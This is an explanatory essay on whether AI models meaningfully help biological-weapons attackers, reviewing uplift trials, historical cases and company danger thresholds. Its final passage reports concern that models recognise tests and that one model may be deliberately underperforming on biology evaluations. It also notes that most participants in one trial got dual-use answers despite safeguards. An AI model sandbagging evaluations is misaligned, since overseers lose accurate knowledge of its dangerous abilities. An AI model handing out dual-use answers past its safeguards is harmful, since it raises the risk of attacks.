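Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. But a person too disorganised to study biology may also be unable to follow good advice.

Nielsen also replies that an attacker need not want the world to end. Many people want power over others, and a terrible weapon is useful as a threat. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles even if its leaders were dead. The group of dangerous users therefore includes governments, which have far more money and skill than a cult.

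It may also be possible to make the group smaller. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it, so opposing them would reduce the danger. The hypothesis is interesting but has little evidence behind it, and his main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel.

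Bostrom expects such efforts to achieve little, estimating that halving the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. In the table's example, halving the attackers from 200 to 100 would cut the yearly risk from 18% to about 10%. The results differ because the table assumes that nearly every attempt fails and that one success is a disaster. Bostrom is instead uncertain, by several factors of ten, about how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology, so halving their number would seldom bring it below the number needed. Reducing the number of attackers is therefore well worth doing while attacks are hard, but it becomes much less useful once they are easy.

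The alternative is to catch them. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that it could entrench a tyranny and does not say that the benefits would outweigh the harms. If Ćirković is right about totalitarianism, such a system might also turn some people into attackers.

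### Defenders get the same AI

If AI helps attackers, it should also help the people who make vaccines and detect outbreaks. Vitalik Buterin (2025) uses this argument in *My response to AI 2027* against a well-known scenario in which AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the same scenario, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a world with such medicine would also have much better defences, and that the scenario is wrong to give only one side extraordinary powers.

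A commenter in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, replies that the defences in the scenario would come from the same AIs plotting the attack, which could withhold them or make them badly. This is a good answer for loss of control, but it doesn't apply to misuse, because a tool without goals would help the vaccine maker as readily as the terrorist. Buterin's objection is therefore stronger for misuse than for the case he was writing about.

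Defence may also be harder than attack. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei as saying that biological agents spread rapidly on their own, while defenders have to detect them, vaccinate people and treat the sick. Nielsen similarly says that defence often requires a whole society to coordinate, and that institutions change more slowly than technology. Even after scientists design a vaccine, factories have to make it, regulators have to approve it, and millions of people have to agree to take it.

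The same reasoning also supports the sceptics. If a defender still has much to do after getting a good answer, an attacker may too. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen roughly a million-fold, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or more damaging. This is only modest evidence, because such attacks were already very rare and reading a genome is very different from making a weapon.

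Defenders can also prepare before they know what the attack will be. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, on which the United States was spending over $300 billion a year as of 2014. The spending covers things like better materials, building codes and alarms, and nobody relies on designing matches that can't burn the wrong things. Safety matches prevent accidents but don't stop arsonists. A similar approach might work for disease. Nielsen reports that space in a high-containment laboratory costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so a rich society could probably afford to make ordinary buildings much safer against disease if it were frightened enough. Poorer countries would find this harder, and a germ that spread among them could still kill a great many people.

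### Nobody knows of such a recipe

Nielsen admits that nobody has found a recipe for ruin, but he offers several reasons not to take much comfort from this. One is that experts can miss a destructive possibility that is right in front of them. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

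Ruin could be easy to cause even though it has never happened by accident. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while someone who understands the subject can search where the danger is likely to be. Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one, and the planet would seem safe. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and the first chemist to make a hot enough spark could set the whole surface alight.

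These examples show that not knowing of a recipe is weak evidence that none exists. They don't show that one does exist, and not knowing of a defence is likewise weak evidence that there is none. Nielsen himself warns elsewhere against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". AI Impacts adds that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with quite advanced AI.

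Nielsen also describes the opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He now thinks it is better to ask *how* vulnerable the world is. Nobody could have wiped out humanity in 1900, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. That question is more useful for judging misuse, because the case for caution doesn't depend on a recipe that kills everyone. A weapon that killed a million people would not meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but preventing one would be reason enough to withhold an answer.

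### Institutions have adapted before

People have often dealt with dangerous technologies as the problems appeared. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, largely solved the ozone hole problem. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years. Nielsen calls the appeal to institutions the best sceptical response, and expects this approach to work well in the short term.

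Bostrom doubts that the current way of dealing with new threats will keep working if AI finds them ten or a hundred times faster. He also thinks markets provide safety mainly where customers can see a danger and would be harmed by it themselves. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, but the victims of a biological weapon will mostly be people who never used the AI that helped design it. He points out that the superpowers had decades to remove a nuclear danger that both sides recognised, and managed only limited disarmament. With some discoveries, he thinks, there might be only days or even hours of warning.

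Ćirković would start earlier, by mapping which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. Biologists have done something like this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Nielsen recounts that many of the scientists working towards mirror life concluded that it might be catastrophic, published a warning and publicly gave up the work. The precedent is encouraging, but it depended on a small group of specialists who could agree to stop. A detailed map would also help an attacker, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Nielsen cut a section on particular viruses from the published version of his 2026 talk, although everything in that section was already public.

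Institutions can control materials as well as information. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was so simple that he would rather not explain it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen thinks this may be because the nuclear material is still so hard to get.

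## The case that knowledge is rarely what stops an attacker

Building a nuclear weapon takes nuclear material, which no AI's answer can supply. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons think biology has many similar barriers, including materials, money, practical skill and secrecy. But scientists published instructions for most of the relevant techniques decades ago, as Abi Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge*.

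### Skill that instructions leave out

Olvera explains tacit knowledge with the pipette, a precise eye dropper that biologists use constantly. A written procedure may say to "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the amount and the instrument, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Biologists learn this as plumbers and surgeons do, by working beside someone who knows how.

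A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera was exaggerating and that most such tasks need only basic coordination and first-year university chemistry. That may well be true of any single task. The history of whole weapons programmes is better evidence for the sceptics, because experts with full instructions still got stuck.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet institute that designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed procedures and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. Even so, the plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff needed scientists from the institute to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of further testing. She concludes that no single person holds all the knowledge a programme needs. Individuals hold some of it and may not know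 they have it. Teams hold some collectively and lose it when they break up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work.

Secrecy makes this worse, because people learn by comparing failures with colleagues, and the managers of a covert programme tend to put avoiding detection ahead of that. A serious programme also leaves many traces, and Montague (2023) thinks intelligence services should concentrate on finding them.

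Sceptics can also point to a long run of similar warnings. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, examined the fear that new methods of engineering organisms would soon let amateurs make weapons at home. A 2008 article they quote described a future in which almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage, but no wave of attacks by amateurs followed. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the latest warning, although none of the earlier technologies could advise a user on why an experiment had failed.

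In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) add that worrying about the wrong thing does harm. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical agent in Ukraine and the US government closes offices that specialise in such threats. They allow that the concerns about AI may be valid, and their argument is about priorities, so it doesn't show that the danger from AI is small.

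### Aum Shinrikyo

Sceptics most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and, according to Olvera, an estimated $1 billion in wealth. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult released what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed nobody. It killed about 20 people with sarin, a nerve gas, in 1994 and 1995.

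Much of what historians know about the cult's failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study based partly on interviews with former members. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult most likely never had a harmful agent. Its virologist lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to grow. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", because if the cult had solved one problem, several others would probably have stopped it.

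The cult was also a bad place to do science. Danzig's team found that its leaders exaggerated their progress to please the guru, Shoko Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Rosenau argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that a paranoid and sometimes violent group, prone to fantasy, is poorly suited to such work. The police were remarkably lax, but they still disrupted its weapons work by accident. After they arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

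People who worry about AI draw a different lesson from the same events. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that AI could now help a group avoid some of the cult's known mistakes. Nielsen fears that AI will increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". Bleek also warns that later groups may be less inept.

The cult had strong evidence that its first product was harmless. Test animals stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. The cult released it anyway. Good advice would surely have helped, but it is of limited use to people who ignore their own results. A future group might pay more attention.

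### Five stages

An attack has to succeed at every stage, from planning to release, so the chances multiply. Suppose there are five stages, and an attacker who reaches any of them has a 30% chance of getting through it. All the numbers here are invented. The chance of getting through all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%,

or about 1 in 400.

If AI raises the chance of success at one stage, such as planning, from 30% to 90%, the overall chance triples to 0.73%. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to 0.81%, because the other four stages are as hard as before. More modest help at every stage has a much larger effect, since raising all five from 30% to 60% brings the overall chance to 7.8%, 32 times the original figure.

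| Stages that AI raises from 30% to 60% | Chance of success overall | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49% | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.97% | 4 times |
| 3 | 1.9% | 8 times |
| 4 | 3.9% | 16 times |
| 5 | 7.8% | 32 times |

Much of the dispute is about which row of this table is most accurate. People who see AI as a better library expect it to help with planning and little else, while people who see it as an expert on call expect it to help at most stages. The argument that knowledge is rarely what stops an attacker is weaker for attacks on financial software, though these face other obstacles.

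Help with a single stage could still matter if there are many attackers. If 200 people each made one independent attempt, tripling each one's chance from 0.24% to 0.73% would raise the chance of at least one success from about 39% to about 77%. The history of failed and abandoned plots suggests that 30% a stage is far too high, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

Real stages also differ in difficulty. If an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four stages and a 1% chance of completing a fifth, the chance of completing all five is 0.66%. Perfect help with the four easy stages raises that only to 1%, but raising the hard one from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. So it matters which stages AI helps with as well as how many, and if the hardest is getting the materials, good answers to scientific questions may barely raise the attacker's chance of success.

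Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a fuller version of the model in which weak attackers greatly outnumber powerful ones. If an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful attacker, because weak ones fail at too many steps. But if there are fewer steps, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source. A technology that lets people skip a step could therefore change both how likely an attack is and who would be most likely to carry it out.

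The five-stage calculation also assumes the attacker gets only one try at each stage. With three independent tries, a 30% chance of passing each stage becomes about 66%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 12%. In practice the tries are not independent, because someone who doesn't know why the first one failed will probably fail again in the same way. Each attempt also gives the police another chance to notice. Aum kept trying for years without much sign of improvement. If AI can explain why an attempt failed, the next one is more likely to succeed, which could help an attacker more than a better plan would.

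### What the evidence showed in 2024

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that current AI posed no immediate biological risk. They examined two threat models, or accounts of how AI might lead to harm. In one, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. In the other, specialised AI trained on biological data helps someone design a new or more dangerous agent.

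For the first threat model, Peppin and colleagues found four published studies. One did not compare AI with the internet, so it could not measure uplift, and none of the other three clearly showed a statistically significant gain. They knew of no study that connected better information with success at any later stage, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. For the second threat model, they found no known case of anyone using such tools to cause harm. The tools were also unreliable, and they required data that were expensive to produce, as well as expert users.

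Most of this case rests on a lack of evidence, as the authors acknowledged. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk, and asked researchers to study the whole chain of stages instead of testing only models' knowledge. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models and have an interest in light regulation, but the gaps they identified were real.

The final version, published in June 2025, kept the conclusion. It also discussed newer models, including one that OpenAI said could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Two of its authors, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the same month. That report expressed more concern. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts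 Say*, it said evidence that AI contributes to the risk of biological and other such weapons had grown since March, with developers reporting "capability jumps". This suggests that a review of studies from 2023 and 2024 was quickly becoming out of date, though it does not amount to a retraction.

Newer evidence has weakened the finding about planning the most, since Anthropic's trials found large gains in written plans. It has done less to weaken the criticism that evidence on the later stages is missing.

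### Whether AI can teach the missing skill

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI can also supply some of the tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a good enough model can help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process, which a website cannot do. The user describes what happened, gets a likely explanation and tries again. A supervisor helps a student in much the same way, but can also watch the student work.

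Moulange's main evidence is a test of practical troubleshooting in virology from the nonprofit SecureBio. Specialists scored 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's best model in early 2025 scored about 45%. Because the model had no laboratory experience, its score is strong evidence that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words. The test doesn't measure whether anyone can carry out the solutions, and Moulange acknowledges that physical skills, such as handling a pipette, are hard to test this way.

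Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners cannot tell good advice from bad. AI-generated procedures can contain serious errors that only an expert would notice, and even correct advice is just more written instruction. The model also depends on what the user reports, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters. Better models will make fewer errors, so a beginner's inability to spot them will matter less. They may not help as much with details the beginner fails to report, unless the beginner can show them what is happening on camera.

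In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic takes this as a hint that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people think. It also hints that AI adds little, at least to tasks this easy, because people managed without it. The pilot was too small to settle either point.

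Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives without formal training. But making explosives is chemistry, and Danzig drew the opposite lesson from Aum, which succeeded with a chemical weapon and failed with biological ones. In Danzig's view, a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Brent and McKelvey also found that models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on laboratory work relevant to weapons. Their evidence comes from conversations with the models, so it doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions.

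Neither side's argument about beginners applies well to trained scientists, who already have most of the practical skill. They may need help only with a neighbouring speciality, as Aum's virologist did with bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to test the solutions in a laboratory. Bleek counts only one other known non-government attempt like Aum's, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence scientist sent them, though some experts still dispute this.

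The scarcity of trained people has probably been a great protection. If one person in a million would commit mass murder on this scale, roughly Bostrom's guess, then a group of 30,000 people with the necessary skills and materials would contain 0.03 such people on average. If AI and easier access to equipment enlarged the group to three million, it would contain three. AI might have this effect by helping people with laboratory training work outside their own fields, even if it could not turn complete beginners into biologists.

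## How much AI help changes what people can do in biology

AI greatly improves people's results on written biology tasks, but in laboratory trials its effect has been small or too uncertain to measure. This roughly fits the view that practical skill is the main obstacle. However, the trials tested only beginners using models from 2025 or earlier, and the people most able to make a weapon are trained biologists.

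### What the models know

In early 2025, an OpenAI model beat specialists on a troubleshooting test called the Virology Capabilities Test. Götting and colleagues (2025) compiled its 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right 1 time in 32, or about 3%. The specialists averaged 22%, even with internet access.

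Models now do much better than the 2025 model did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship. The model scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, which makes the result more believable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports 58%.

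Small differences in score between recent models are weak evidence of a difference in ability. When Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about three points over its predecessor could easily be noise of the same kind.

Results in other parts of biology are less consistent. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. It still scored far above the typical expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. But on a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 44% in early 2026, while experts scored 54%.

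None of these tests involves a human user, so none measures uplift. A user may ask the wrong question, or get the right answer and be unable to act on it.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could make use of the models' knowledge. People with little biology training worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. One group could use AI and the other had only the internet. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

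A roughly fourfold gain could be a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, so the ratio does not show how good the beginners became. The comparison with experts is more informative. Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the problem sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three.

The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Presumably some people asked poor questions or rejected good answers, so more practice with AI might increase the uplift. About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. These results are the best evidence so far for the view that answers alone can be dangerous, at least for the stages of an attack that take place at a desk.

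Planning an attack is closer to the real worry than answering test questions, and the results on planning have changed quickly. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and plans written without it. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 that year found small gains that could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

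In early 2025 Anthropic reported that AI helped beginners a little, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year the company ran a small trial with Claude Opus 4, in which plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% when written with AI and 25% when written with only the internet. Both scores are for written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

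### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how AI help affects laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI or with only the internet. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble laboratory work on viruses.

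Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people without it completed the main sequence of tasks, or about four people and five people. On a typical individual task, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have cut success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

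This result favours the sceptics. AI made beginners about four times as accurate on on-screen tasks but had no clear effect on whether they could do the work by hand. The interval for work by hand ends at 2.62 and the interval for on-screen accuracy starts at 2.63, so the two do not quite overlap. The studies measured different things with different people, but the difference in AI's effect is probably real.

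The trial does not rule out a large effect, however, because small gains multiply over a chain of stages. If each of five stages has a 30% chance of success and AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, overall success becomes 5.8 times as likely. At the bottom of the interval, 0.74, it becomes about a fifth as likely, and at the top, 2.62, it becomes 123 times as likely. The number of people who finished does not show such a gain, but with four in one group and five in the other, the counts are too small to exclude one.

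A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten beginners to get bacteria to produce a human protein. Those with AI did somewhat better, but with only ten people the difference could easily be due to chance. In both trials, wrong answers from the AI sometimes delayed participants, and they also lacked the basic skills to act on good answers.

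The two trials suggest that a chatbot in 2025 probably could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in one summer, but they don't show what a determined beginner could do with a year to practise.

### Trained biologists

Trained biologists start with skills that the beginners lacked. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, biologists with PhD-level training worked out a difficult virology procedure on paper. They scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 and the internet as with the internet alone. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 such biologists wrote procedures for a catastrophic scenario. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers considered none of the plans fully workable.

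The second ratio is lower, at about 1.7, but this doesn't mean that the newer model helped less. The tasks differed, and a group that starts at 0.37 can multiply its score by at most 2.7, because the maximum score is 1. AI closed about 43% of the gap between the biologists' score without it and a perfect score.

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed. The specialists then rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Such help would have been useful to Aum Shinrikyo's virologist. No specialist rated the model at 4. The chemists disagreed with one another, with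 two comparing the model to a knowledgeable expert and a third rating it 0.

Another exercise tested whether AI lets a general biologist do a specialist's work. Anthropic and a partner organisation set up five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

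Every team had AI, so the exercise can't show how much it contributed to this. In the informed opinion of seven of the nine participants, the task would have been impossible without it. If AI does let generalists replace specialists, that is more worrying than a modest improvement in what beginners can do.

The experts also caught mistakes that others would have missed. Mythos 5.1 made some errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as if they were known figures, and told users that practical obstacles would not matter. It readily revised its plans, but only when a user knew enough to object. When a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced biological agent, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found they had to rely on their own expertise to get useful answers.

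This suggests that AI helps most when people already have some skill. OpenAI's 2024 study is weak evidence for the same conclusion. With GPT-4, the accuracy of 50 experts rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, while that of 50 students rose by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. A small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt is some evidence against it. Trained biologists predicted the effects of a hypothetical threat outside their field, and those with AI did slightly worse because some of them believed false statements from the model.

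Sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can fairly say that all of this still exists only on paper. But some trained people may have the motive to go further, since Anthropic says it blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

### Biological design and new ideas

In 2024 Peppin and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that specialised biological AI programs needed expert users. General models can now do much of the work those experts did.

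Anthropic tested this with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, using a task about RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Participants receive RNA sequences, each scored for an unidentified property, then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts with a two-hour limit on its use of computing tools. Its average prediction score was higher than the scores of 90% of the people, and its best prediction score was higher than all of theirs. On average, its designs beat the best designs of at least three-quarters of them.

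The model also improved on every measure when it could read reports of eight earlier attempts by an older model and had a day to work. Secret weapons programmes have found it very hard to learn from other people's failures. But these failures were well-documented, scored computer runs, whereas a failed laboratory experiment often leaves no sign of what went wrong.

In another of SecureBio's tests, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI program from the scientific papers that describe it. SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the published program's performance, depending on the task. The model works as an agent in this test, but a user would only have to ask for the result. Removing a specialised program from the internet would therefore offer less protection than it once did if the paper describing it and suitable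 data remained available.

These results favour the view that dangerous answers are a serious problem, but they show only that a model can predict well. A model that can predict one measured property of a molecule may still be unable to predict how a whole organism will behave. Anthropic describes such tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient.

Models seem much weaker at coming up with new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading pandemic experts gave GPT-6.2 Astra short, open-ended prompts, imitating an attacker without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tended to return to one design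 however people worded the request.

This weakness is odd given that models have solved famous problems in mathematics. One likely reason is that a biological idea, unlike a proof, has to be tested by experiment. If so, the weakness may shrink as models get better at predicting experimental results. OpenAI now tests that ability with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. It asks the model how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. A model that did this well could help its user avoid many failed experiments.

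OpenAI has also had an outside company test how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can run by itself. The simulated project involved harmless organisms and would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

### The danger levels that companies say their models have reached

AI companies define levels of biological danger and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two main levels, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones. OpenAI's definitions in the table come from the April 2025 version of its safety framework.

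| Level | What a model at this level could do | Latest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it (September 2026) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short |
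| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help beginners to create known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have reached it (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people | OpenAI places both models below it |

Developers first applied the lower levels as a precaution. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. That year OpenAI also treated an early agent as High, although it said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner. Saying that a model has "reached" a level can therefore mean only that its developer can no longer confidently rule out the capability.

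The companies have since made stronger claims. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 beats experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they "could not find anywhere else". Fable is the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are direct claims of uplift, but they rest mostly on written work and expert opinion.

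In the same document, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. By September it had judged Mythos 5.1 only modestly more capable, and it kept the finding because of the weaknesses its testers had seen. The model lacked original ideas, rarely challenged a bad plan, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and ignored limits such as a laboratory's staff size.

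That decision depends heavily on human judgement, because the model already does very well on the automatic tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, raises this dependence on labour-intensive human tests as an issue. The dependence seems unavoidable for now, since an automatic test can't easily measure whether a plan is original or sensible. But it means a few reviewers have a large influence on the result, and Anthropic, which sells the model, decides how to weigh what they say.

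The levels can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for new weapons since the previous report. "Not reached" may therefore mean slightly different things in documents from different months.

In 2025, OpenAI's framework measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if it added little to what people could already get from other AI systems. This baseline makes sense for tracking how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, but it is less useful for judging the effect of releasing one more model.

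Scores for OpenAI's latest models fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the higher rating in biology but isn't confident about it. Anthropic has since released a newer model in the same two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

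### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about statistics. Suppose 6.6% of beginners can complete a sequence of laboratory tasks with the internet alone, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and AI doubles that. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group, and Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten people altogether. Finding "no significant difference" in trials this small is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

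The models are also out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in 2026. Since then the best score on the virology test has risen from about 45% to about 61%. A repeat with current models might find more uplift, although the beginners' manual skills would be no better.

Another reason is that researchers give participants different versions of a model. In RAND's 2024 study, people used public models, which refused some of their questions, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less. Tests of public models show roughly how much help an ordinary customer can get, while tests of models without safeguards show how much someone could get by stealing a model, defeating its safeguards, or using an open-weight model of similar ability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores, so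 its 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra measures the model's knowledge and doesn't show how much of it the public can get.

Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It also suspects that this version has somewhat worse scientific judgement than the finished model. If so, the expert ratings may slightly understate what Mythos 5.1 can do.

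Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, might be deliberately doing badly on the biology questions. His worry is a general suspicion about models, and the small drop in scores is poor evidence for it.

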